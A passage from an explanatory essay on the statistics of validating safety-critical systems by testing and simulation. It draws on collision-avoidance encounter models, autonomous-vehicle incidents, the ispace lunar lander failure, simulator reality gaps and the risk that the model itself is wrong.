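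The crash alone is weak evidence of the rate. One crash in 5 million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. Cruise's estimate lies within that interval, but its narrower range must be based on the driving records and simulations.

Neither Cruise's filing nor Koopman's analysis mentions any simulation of this case before the crash. There may have been one, because one of the two investigation reports is heavily redacted and both exclude Cruise's safety practices. Cruise would have had to simulate 1 billion to 10 billion miles to estimate the rate by plain Monte Carlo with a relative error of 10 per cent. The simulator would also have had to include pedestrians thrown into the lane by another car, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" after regulators asked about it.

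### Road miles and dangerous encounters

Deaths are rare enough to make road testing even harder. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated the distances needed to match the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

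Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Common events need much less driving. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would match the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and called for other methods, including simulation. The problem is worse for a team that changes its rules often, because miles driven under the old rule are only indirect evidence about the new one.

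Most miles are uneventful, and simulating them is largely a waste of computing time. Engineers can save that time by starting each run at a dangerous encounter:

total risk = rate of dangerous encounters × probability that an encounter ends in failure.

Suppose one trip in 10,000 contains a dangerous encounter, and one such encounter in 100 ends in failure. The overall risk is one failure per million trips. To estimate it with a relative error of 10 per cent, plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million simulated trips. If every run starts at an encounter, about 10,000 runs give the same precision for the probability of failure in an encounter. The TCAS engineers saved runs this way by simulating encounters instead of whole flights.

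The price is that the encounter rate has to come from somewhere else, and any error in it carries straight through to the result. If the true rate is three times the assumed one, so is the true risk. When the errors are independent and fairly small, they combine approximately as

(relative error of total risk)² ≈ (relative error of encounter rate)² + (relative error of failure probability)².

More simulation reduces only the error in the estimated probability of failure once a dangerous situation arises. Even if the TCAS engineers had known exactly how often a vertical chase ends in a collision, the collision risk would still have had a thirtyfold uncertainty because the rate of chases did.

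Data on Cruise's encounters are also scarce. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, counts five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians among the reports it analysed. With only five events, the estimated rate of pedestrian collisions has a relative error of about 45 per cent. A simulation of the pull-over rule would need the rate of an even rarer event, a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path.

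This problem affects comparisons between two rules less. If both rules face the same kind of encounter at the same rate, the rate cancels when the designers divide one risk by the other. But if the new rule helps in one kind of encounter and does harm in another, which rule is safer depends on how common each kind is. The designers also have to recognise every kind of encounter that can end in failure, because any kind they leave out adds nothing to the calculated risk.

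### Can testing establish a rate of one in a billion?

Engineers commonly set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for software whose failure could bring down an aeroplane. Two papers from 1993 argue that nobody can establish such a rate by testing alone.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the amount of testing required. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy or 340 years with a thousand. They then examine two possible shortcuts.

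One approach uses statistical models to extrapolate the time between failures, which lengthens as programmers find and remove faults. Butler and Finelli found that this also requires far too much testing to support a claim about such low failure rates.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write their own versions of the same program and run them side by side. If each of two versions has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But experiments have found that separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, perhaps because the same inputs are difficult for every team. To verify independence at this level, engineers would need about as much testing as they hoped to avoid.

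Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how confident a clean test should make an assessor. Suppose the assessor starts with no preference among the possible failure rates and then sees *t* hours without a failure. Bayes' rule gives the probability of surviving another *s* hours:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

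When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. So after ten thousand hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another ten thousand without one, and there is almost no reason for confidence that it would run a billion. To expect a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, an assessor must have believed before the test that the system was nearly that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for such a belief, including experience with similar products, good development methods and mathematical proof, and judged that none could justify figures in this range.

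Both papers are about what engineers can demonstrate in advance, and they leave open the possibility that very reliable software exists. The good safety records of airliners with computerised flight controls, a common objection, are therefore consistent with both papers. Such a record takes many years of service to accumulate, so the people who must approve a new rule do not yet have one for it.

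A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits a danger that causes one failure per million hours. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, ten times the limit, and more failure-free runs in the same simulator would not reduce it. Importance sampling and splitting, which steer a simulation towards failures, reduce the number of runs needed, but they cannot reveal a danger that the simulator omits.

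Designers can also avoid such long tests by simulating only encounters, as EUROCONTROL did when it compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II. But the radar data behind its encounters covered only about 12 million flight hours. By the rule of three, a kind of encounter that never appeared in those data could still occur as often as once per 4 million flight hours. If every such encounter ended in a collision, the collision rate would be 250 times the limit of one per billion hours. The comparison is still good evidence about the kinds of encounter in the data, which is what designers need for many rule changes. To establish an overall collision rate of one per billion hours, they would also need evidence, such as monitoring in service, that no important kind of encounter is missing.

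### Choosing the best of many rules

Designers often test several versions of a rule, with different speed limits or waiting times, and keep the one with the fewest failures. This makes the chosen version look safer than it is, because its low count may come partly from lucky draws.

Suppose ten versions are equally safe, and each is expected to fail 10 times in its own independent sample. The counts will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average about 5.5. A team that picks the version with the lowest count and reports that count would claim to have cut failures by about 45 per cent, even though that version is no safer than the others.

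This selection bias is proportionally smaller when there are more failures. With 100 expected failures for each version, the lowest count averages about 85, an apparent improvement of 15 per cent. Running all ten versions on the same scenarios also helps if they share most of their failures. If eight of each version's ten expected failures are common to all versions, the lowest count averages about 8.2.

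The remedy is to run the winner on fresh scenarios, not used to choose it, and report only that result. In the example with ten equal versions, the winner's expected count returns to 10. The designers should also run the old rule on the fresh scenarios for a paired comparison. Running only these two rules takes far less computing than rerunning every version.

The same caution applies when designers repair a rule after studying its failures. If they tighten the visibility condition of the rolling-stop rule, the repaired rule will probably do well on the scenarios that prompted the repair, so they should judge it on new ones. Engineers had refined part of the TCAS proposal on about sixty encounters, and that part did harm in other encounters.

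Fresh scenarios lose their value with repeated use. If the winner does badly and the designers adjust it and retest it on the same scenarios, those scenarios have become part of the selection, so the next version needs a new set.

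## Where do the simulated scenarios come from, and how much does the choice matter?

Designers can replay recorded traffic, fit a statistical model to it, draw parameters from ranges set by experts, or generate scenes with a neural network. The choice can change the estimated risk severalfold, and sometimes changes which of two systems looks safer. Testing on fresh scenarios guards against a system doing well by chance, but if the fresh scenarios come from the same distribution as the old ones, they have the same faults.

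### Fitting a model to recorded traffic

Near-collisions are too rare in radar data for engineers to test a collision-avoidance system on recorded encounters alone, so they use the recordings to build an encounter model and draw millions of new encounters from it. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) explains how Lincoln Laboratory built the US model that the laboratory later used to test TCAS version 7.1.

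More than 120 radar sensors supplied about 24 million flight hours of data from December 2007 to August 2008. A filter picked out 393,077 encounters in which two aircraft came close enough for a collision-avoidance system to matter. The engineers removed outliers, smoothed the tracks and filled in the positions between radar reports, which arrived every 5 or 12 seconds.

They estimated two sets of probabilities from these tracks. The first describes how an encounter is arranged, including the altitude layer, the class of airspace, the airspeeds, the angle of approach and the distances at closest approach. The second describes how each aircraft's vertical speed and turn rate change from moment to moment.

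A complete table of such changes would need hundreds of millions of probabilities, too many to estimate even from this much data, so the engineers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. In one of their networks, an aircraft's next vertical speed depends only on its present vertical speed, its altitude layer and its class of airspace. This reduces the number of probabilities to thousands. To create an encounter, the computer draws a starting situation from the first set and then the changes, step by step, from the second.

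*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008), the full technical report, lists what the model leaves out. The model has no specific locations, airways or approach paths. Every encounter involves exactly two aircraft and starts about a minute before they are closest, so the model cannot show how a new rule would affect air traffic control earlier in the flight. Nearly all the recorded aircraft had pilots on board, and the report warns against applying the model to unmanned aircraft without adjustments.

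### How far two traffic models can differ

Espindle and colleagues compared this model with the European one that engineers had used for the TCAS rule change:

| | European model | US model of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data, flight hours | 1.03 million | 24 million |
| Recorded encounters | 2,387 | 393,077 |
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.0023 | 0.0163 |
| Share of aircraft flying level | 35–55% | 60–75% |
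| Near mid-air collisions per encounter, without TCAS | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |
| Risk ratio of the old TCAS rule, one pilot not responding | 23.1% | 9.85% |

The rate of near mid-air collisions that remains with TCAS is the product of the encounter rate, the probability of a near mid-air collision and the risk ratio. If one pilot ignored the advisory in every encounter, the rate would be about 1.5 per million flight hours on the European model and about 5 on the US model. TCAS removes a larger share of the risk on the US model, but the remaining risk per hour is more than three times as high because encounters are seven times as frequent.

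Some of the difference is real. Espindle and colleagues estimate that US airspace was roughly three times as dense as European airspace and had more aircraft flying by sight. If encounters per flight hour rise in proportion to density, density explains a factor of about three in the sevenfold difference. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the models were made, because the European data came from southern England and France, where more of the traffic was near airports, and the two teams processed their data differently.

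Researchers can check a model against recordings that were not used to build it. Espindle and colleagues did this with 10,702 tracks of aircraft in encounters where TCAS had issued an advisory near busy US airports. Below 18,000 feet, 60 to 70 per cent of these aircraft were flying level, much as in the US model. The check is less informative at higher altitudes, where the recordings contained very few encounters.

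### Replays, expert ranges and generated scenes

Replaying recorded traffic keeps details that a fitted model discards. Because the US encounter model contains only pairs of aircraft, Espindle and colleagues used recorded traffic around Boston to test whether the new advisory "Level off" would push aircraft towards a third aircraft. They started with 518 encounters but could reproduce the recorded advisories and the third aircraft in only about a quarter of them. The new software caused no additional advisories against third aircraft in these roughly 130 encounters. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 43.

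Recorded people in a replay also do not react to the simulated car. If a new rule makes the car stop where the recorded car drove on, the recorded car behind will drive through it. Designers can replace the recorded drivers with models that brake and steer, but the result then depends on those models. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, notes that scenes reconstructed from recordings also break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there.

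Experts can also set a range for each parameter and draw values from it at random. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, drew aircraft speeds evenly from 250 to 300 knots and rates of climb from 1,200 to 2,500 feet per minute. This method needs no recordings and gives unusual combinations as much weight as common ones. The share of runs that fail therefore does not estimate real risk, because in real traffic, encounters on straight paths are far more common than those in which aircraft turn and level off.

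Generative world models are the newest source. In February 2026 Waymo introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data, so engineers can run the car's software in scenes the fleet has never encountered. They can describe a scene in words, move other road users, or change what the car did in a recorded drive. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

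Waymo does not report how often these scenes occur on real roads. If a car mishandles three of ten generated scenes with an elephant, that is a good reason to examine the software, but the car's overall risk also depends on how often it meets an elephant.

### Random errors in sensors and pilots

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* shows how much depends on what the designers treat as random. The study compared TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa. It created sets of 50,000 encounters that would each have ended in a near mid-air collision without either system. It first ran every encounter once with perfect sensors and standard pilots, then 20 times with random sensor errors.

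In encounters where aircraft changed their vertical speed without turning, sensor errors raised the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision by about 70 per cent for TCAS II and 120 per cent for ACAS Xa. Where aircraft also turned, the increases were about 25 and 75 per cent. Varying the pilots' reaction times and accelerations as well added a further 13 to 30 per cent for TCAS II and 34 to 600 per cent for ACAS Xa in the sets of encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed.

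These changes were enough to reverse the ranking of ACAS Xa and TCAS II. In encounters with both turns and changes of vertical speed, ACAS Xa had about 13 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS II with standard pilots, but more when the pilots' timing varied.

Small sensor errors can have large effects because they change the advice a collision avoidance system gives. In 20 runs of one encounter with a pilot who did not respond, 13 ended in a near mid-air collision. One set of sensor errors led TCAS II to advise a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically, while another led it to advise a faster descent, and they passed 53 feet apart. Adding altimeter errors only after the simulation, as Chabert's team did, leaves out this effect. In encounters with turns only, this method gave an estimate 5 per cent too low for TCAS II and 39 per cent too low for ACAS Xa, which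 also biased the comparison between the two systems.

### A missing condition

The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because of a landing-software rule that it had not tested in simulations of the right terrain. The rule rejected altimeter readings that differed greatly from the software's own estimate of the altitude, and was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed.

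On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude rose sharply. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on. When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

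ispace (2023) traced the mistake partly to a change of landing site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, the company had tested extensively for the earlier site, on the plains of Lacus Somniorum, but not sufficiently for the terrain at the new one, Atlas. ispace had run many landing simulations and concluded that they did not adequately represent the ground along the route.

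More runs over the same plains would not have helped, since none would have included the cliff. The cliff was a fixed feature of the route, so the lander was bound to meet it, and it was not a rare event in the usual sense. Designers can look for such gaps by taking each condition in a rule and listing everything that could satisfy it. A sudden jump in measured altitude can come from a broken altimeter or from steep ground, and the simulated scenarios should include both.

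*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how unfamiliar conditions affect driving systems that learn from examples. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The same driving system drives both routes, so only the scenario changes.

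Seven learned systems succeeded on average on about 63 per cent of familiar routes and 48 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The average relative fall in success rate was 22.8 per cent. The four strongest systems did worst where the car needed a new kind of behaviour, such as stopping and waiting because vehicles blocked the whole road. All four failed completely when the obstacle was a wall, which in most cases carried a full-size picture of a road.

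Most of the routes could be completed. A rule-based program succeeded on 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, though it received exact information from the simulator and the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios. The choice of scenarios also changed the ranking here. PlanT 2.0 beat TransFuser++ on familiar routes, by 85.0 to 78.5 per cent, but lost to it on unfamiliar ones, by 58.0 to 61.1 per cent.

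Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these results apply to real roads. They also picked the unfamiliar scenarios by hand, so the 22.8 per cent fall cannot be turned into a rate of failures per mile.

### Events that strike together

Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

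On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

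The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though in over 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve and at least three that hindered emergency services, with one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes. It also writes that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so this figure is probably the number of stops.

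The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. An example with otherwise invented figures shows how such a group can suddenly become too small. Suppose all 70 are on duty for 800 cars and each request takes one minute. If a moving car requests help once every 20 minutes on average, about 38 cars are stationary at any time, and an assistant answers each request almost at once.

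Now suppose that each moving car sends a request every five minutes. The assistants can answer 70 requests a minute, which is enough for 350 moving cars. The other 450 cars are stationary, each for more than six minutes. A fourfold rise in requests per moving car has increased the number of stationary cars almost twelvefold.

Simulating one car at one dark signal would not reveal this, however many times the designers ran it, because an assistant would always be free. The scenario has to contain the whole fleet and its shared queue for assistants, and the scenario distribution has to include large power cuts as well as small ones. Success in small power cuts is weak evidence about a large one if only the large one would exceed the assistants' capacity.

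Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company's director of product management said that cars with this information don't need to contact an assistant at dark signals. This exception to the confirmation rule needs its own check. The scenarios should include a region marked by mistake and one where power returns to some junctions before others.

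### People who change their behaviour

A paired comparison assumes that the new rule does not change what people do before the system acts. The simulation also assumes that people will respond to the system as its designers expect.

Pilots have not always responded to TCAS advisories as the standard pilot model assumes. Version 7 introduced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was meant to let pilots keep climbing or descending, but more slowly, so that they stayed closer to their clearance from air traffic control. Espindle and colleagues report that European monitoring from 2001 to 2005 found an unexpectedly high number of pilots doing the opposite, for example by climbing faster. A simulation that used only the standard model would have made this advisory look safer than it was. Version 7.1 replaced the confusing wording.

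People may also adapt over months as they learn what a system does, which could reverse a simulation's result. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car in 1 per cent of its approaches to a junction, and 2 per cent of these cases end in a conflict. A new rule makes the car brake earlier, which halves the share ending in conflict to 1 per cent. The simulation predicts that conflicts will fall from 200 to 100 per million approaches. But if pedestrians notice that the cars brake early and begin to step out three times as often, there will be 300. The rule reduces conflicts only if pedestrians step out less than twice as often as before, and recordings made before the rule came in cannot show whether that will be the case.

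Scenarios built from recorded behaviour include people's adaptations to the old rule. When EUROCONTROL built the encounter model for its ACAS Xa study, it removed the effects of TCAS advisories from the recorded tracks wherever the radar data included a message about the advisory. Otherwise, the simulated aircraft would already have been manoeuvring in response to TCAS advisories before ACAS Xa issued any. This correction can remove single manoeuvres, but not the habits that pilots and controllers have formed over years of flying with TCAS.

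### Testing how much the distribution matters

Designers can rarely remove all these doubts, but they can find out which ones would change the decision. The most direct way is to repeat the comparison with several scenario distributions, as the TCAS engineers did with their encounter models. If the preferred rule changes with the distribution, the designers have to find out which difference between the distributions is responsible.

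Some of this needs no new runs. If the designers have sorted their scenarios into kinds, the overall failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each *w* is the share of one kind and each *p* is its failure probability. To try different shares, they change the weights and add up again.

Aviation engineers do this for pilots. They simulate the encounters once with both pilots responding and once with one pilot ignoring the advice, and then combine the results for any response rate *R*:

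P = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one ignores).

For the old TCAS rule, Espindle and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.61 per cent when both pilots responded to the advice and 9.85 per cent when one ignored it. Averaging the two, weighted by a response rate of 90 per cent, gives a risk ratio of 2.4 per cent. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites a European analysis that found a response rate close to 90 per cent and an American one, from the areas around 20 large airports, that found a rate of only 62 per cent. At 62 per cent, the weighted average is 4.7 per cent.

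But the formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds, where TCAS has no effect and the risk ratio is 100 per cent. If each pilot responds independently with probability *R*, the combined risk ratio is

R² × 1.61% + 2R(1 − R) × 9.85% + (1 − R)² × 100%.

This gives 4.1 per cent at a response rate of 90 per cent and 19.7 per cent at 62 per cent. The second figure is probably too high, because pilots often ignore an advisory when they can see the other aircraft. Still, how often both pilots fail to respond matters a great deal, and the engineers can look for such cases in radar data.

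Reweighting works only for scenarios that the old runs contain. If none of ispace's simulations included a cliff, reweighting them could not have added one. Reweighting is also unreliable for scenarios with few examples in the old runs. If 1,000 of 100,000 runs involve a cyclist and the designers raise the share of cyclists from 1 to 30 per cent, each of those 1,000 runs counts thirty times as much as before, and so does any chance excess of failures among them.

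Designers should separate randomness in the world from their own uncertainty about how often things happen. Whether a cyclist appears at the next junction is random, and that randomness averages out over many runs. But the share of approaches to a junction that involve a cyclist is a fixed number that the designers may not know, and they can't learn it by running more simulations. They should therefore choose one plausible share, hold it constant for a whole batch of scenarios, and then repeat the batch with another.

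Suppose, in another invented example, that a rolling-stop exception adds 20 conflicts per 10,000 approaches when a cyclist is present and prevents 0.4 per 10,000 when none is, because fewer cars are hit from behind. If cyclists are present in 1 per cent of approaches, the exception prevents a net 20 or so conflicts per million approaches. If they are present in 3 per cent, it causes a net 21 or so. A simulation that drew a new share for every scenario would average the two and find almost no difference between the rules. The separate batches show that the exception is safer only where cyclists are present in less than about 2 per cent of approaches, so the designers should count cyclists at the junctions where the cars will use it.

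## How far can the simulator itself be trusted?

Engineers can trust a simulator in conditions where they have checked it against real runs, but they have the fewest real runs for dangerous situations. Counting cyclists at a junction improves the estimate of how often each scenario occurs, but the simulator still has to calculate what happens when a cyclist rides out from behind a van. Errors in that calculation distort the failure probabilities p₁, p₂, … in the sum p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, so reweighting the scenarios, which changes only the shares w₁, w₂, …, cannot correct them.

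### What a simulator can get wrong

The simulated car may brake or turn differently from the real one. The simulated camera images may be too clean, so that the car recognises a cyclist it would miss on a wet evening. Simulated people may react unrealistically when the car does something that no car did in the recordings. Engineers also sometimes replace part of the car's software with a stand-in. For example, they may skip the perception software, which identifies objects in the sensor data, and give the car everyone's exact position, so that it never overlooks anybody in the test.

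These errors can hide real failures or produce failures that would not happen on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first false confidence and the second a false alarm. They surveyed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. The difference matters because more realistic images may not change how a car behaves, while a small timing error can decide whether it brakes soon enough.

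### A small car on a real and a simulated track

For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of a small robotic car and its indoor tracks. They ran the real and simulated cars through the same courses, with obstacles in the same places, and counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

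The tests covered two driving systems. One was end-to-end, a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate programs for detecting obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it. In a third test set-up, called mixed reality, the real car drove while a computer inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data.

| Course and driving system | Failures, real car | Failures, full simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
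|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harder course, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder course, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulation was wrong about both systems. The end-to-end system also failed all five runs when the real car drove on purely simulated images, which suggests that the images were at fault, not the simulated physics. The modular system's four failures in the real car came from its perception. When the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so a test that supplied those positions would have missed all four failures.

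The physics had errors too. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45 per cent too small on left turns and 14 per cent too small on right turns. The researchers suspect someone calibrated the simulator on right turns. Its braking distance was about 12 per cent too short.

These percentages apply to one small car driving slowly indoors, and there were few runs. An exact test gives a probability of about 0.08 for a split at least as uneven as four failures in eight against none in eight, so chance could explain that row. The probability is 0.008 for none in five against five in five.

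### Checking full-size cars

Repeating a real drive in the simulator isolates the simulator's errors, because the scenario is the same in both. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) did this with several vehicle models and one recorded lap of a track, comparing the vehicle's largest sideways deviation from its planned path. Some models missed the real value by about 0.1 m on average, and others by 0.3 to 0.4 m, an error of more than 40 per cent. Because there was only one real lap, the normal variation between laps is unknown, and the smaller error may fall within it.

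Engineers can also test whether a simulator predicts the outcomes of many recorded drives. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reruns of the same scenes. For each pair, they compared how close the car came to another vehicle. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995.

They then used 781 further simulated scenes to sharpen the estimate of the real average. If *F* is the real result of a paired drive, *G* the simulated result of the same drive, and *G′* the result of a scene that was only simulated, the estimate is

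μ̂ = average of (F − βG) + average of βG′.

The first average corrects for the simulator's error on the paired drives, and β sets how heavily the simulation counts. With *n* real drives and *k* extra simulated ones, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² k / (k + n),

where ρ is the correlation. Here, 138 real drives with simulation gave the precision of 807 without it. The gain depends on the correlation. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and simulation barely improved the estimate until the researchers trained a correction on some of the real tests.

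Simulated values can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. A simulator that always halved the distance to the nearest vehicle would correlate perfectly with reality, which is why the estimate needs the real drives. The reruns also used the same driving software in scenes rebuilt from its own drives, so the car was unlikely to leave its recorded path. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the simulator would do after a rule change that sends the car along a different path.

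A third check compares rates, such as emergency stops per 100,000 miles, in simulation and on the road. This tests the simulator and the scenario distribution together, so their errors can offset each other. If the distribution has half as many cyclists as real streets and the simulated car is twice as likely to have a conflict with each one, the rate of conflicts with cyclists will look correct.

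### Why agreement on common events is weak evidence about rare ones

A fleet may drive enough miles to check a simulator's predictions of common events closely, but too few to check its predictions of rare ones well. Suppose a simulator predicts 120 emergency stops over a certain distance and the real fleet makes 130. The standard error of such a count is about √120, or 11, so the two figures agree well. Suppose the simulator also predicts one serious collision per 10 million miles, and the fleet has driven 5 million miles without one. If the prediction is right, the chance of seeing no collisions over that distance is 61 per cent. If the true rate is five times higher, the chance is still 8 per cent.

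Agreement on the emergency stops gives limited reassurance about collisions, which often involve different physics. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports a close match in lap time, with a simulated best of 58.829 seconds and a real best of 58.763, a difference of about 0.1 per cent. The match is less impressive than it looks, because lap time combines many effects, and differences between the simulated and real cars can partly cancel over a lap. The real car, for example, had a more powerful drivetrain but a slower engine response.

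*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real runs in which a car swung round to face the other way. For the same rotation, the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real peak roll, so anyone using it to count rollovers could easily count too few. The researchers found this defect only by comparing the simulated measurements with real ones, and few teams have real measurements of a car that is close to overturning.

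Models of other drivers have a similar weakness. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) notes that researchers originally developed the standard car-following and lane-changing models to reproduce traffic flow, and that these models have limited realism in conflicts. A model can reproduce the average speed and spacing on a motorway without representing drivers who look down at their phones. Models trained on recordings may be more realistic, but recordings contain few crashes.

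### ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification for judging whether a simulator is fit for testing automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international standard of its kind. It qualifies the virtual test environment at three levels:

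1. The performance of the simulation environment.
2. The process by which its makers developed it.
3. The way testers use it.

A simulator that is accurate enough for one test may be unsuitable for another. One that gives the car exact positions instead of simulating its perception may be good enough for testing how smoothly the car brakes, but not for testing a rolling-stop rule that depends on detecting cyclists.

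In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and colleagues developed a procedure for qualifying simulators based on the purpose of the test and the conditions in which the car will drive. They checked their approach with track tests, which are useful for comparing simulated braking and steering with the real thing but can't include crashes that are too dangerous to stage.

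A manufacturer can use the qualification to support an application under UN Regulation 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements. The qualification covers only the simulator, so tests in a qualified simulator can still show that a car is dangerous. Engineers would need data from real crashes to check the simulator on rare events, and no qualification can provide that data. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless-car company that contributed to the standard, hopes the standard will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

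### The chance that the model is wrong

In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute consider what to believe when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster. Their argument has four steps:

1. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound.
2. It may be unsound, because of a wrong theory, a wrong model or a mistake in the arithmetic.
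3. If it is unsound, the probability of disaster may be much higher than the calculated figure.
4. The overall probability has to include both possibilities.

If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the calculation is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a simulation gives a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the risk is one in ten thousand. The overall risk is

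0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the simulated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Even if the simulation had given a risk of zero, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

The second step has good support. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The possible errors in a Monte Carlo check include a wrong scenario distribution and a bug in the simulator's code.

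The 1 per cent and the one in ten thousand are guesses, and the result of one in a million is no more reliable than they are. But anyone who accepts the simulated figure of one in a billion is also guessing, because that figure is right only if the product of the two numbers is negligible. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk when it is wrong would have to be well below one in ten million, and that needs its own evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers commonly have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert estimates, and have no alternative when they have to make a choice.

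The model could also overstate the risk, which matters when the simulated risk is one in a hundred. When the simulated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would create a disastrous black hole, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any calculation.

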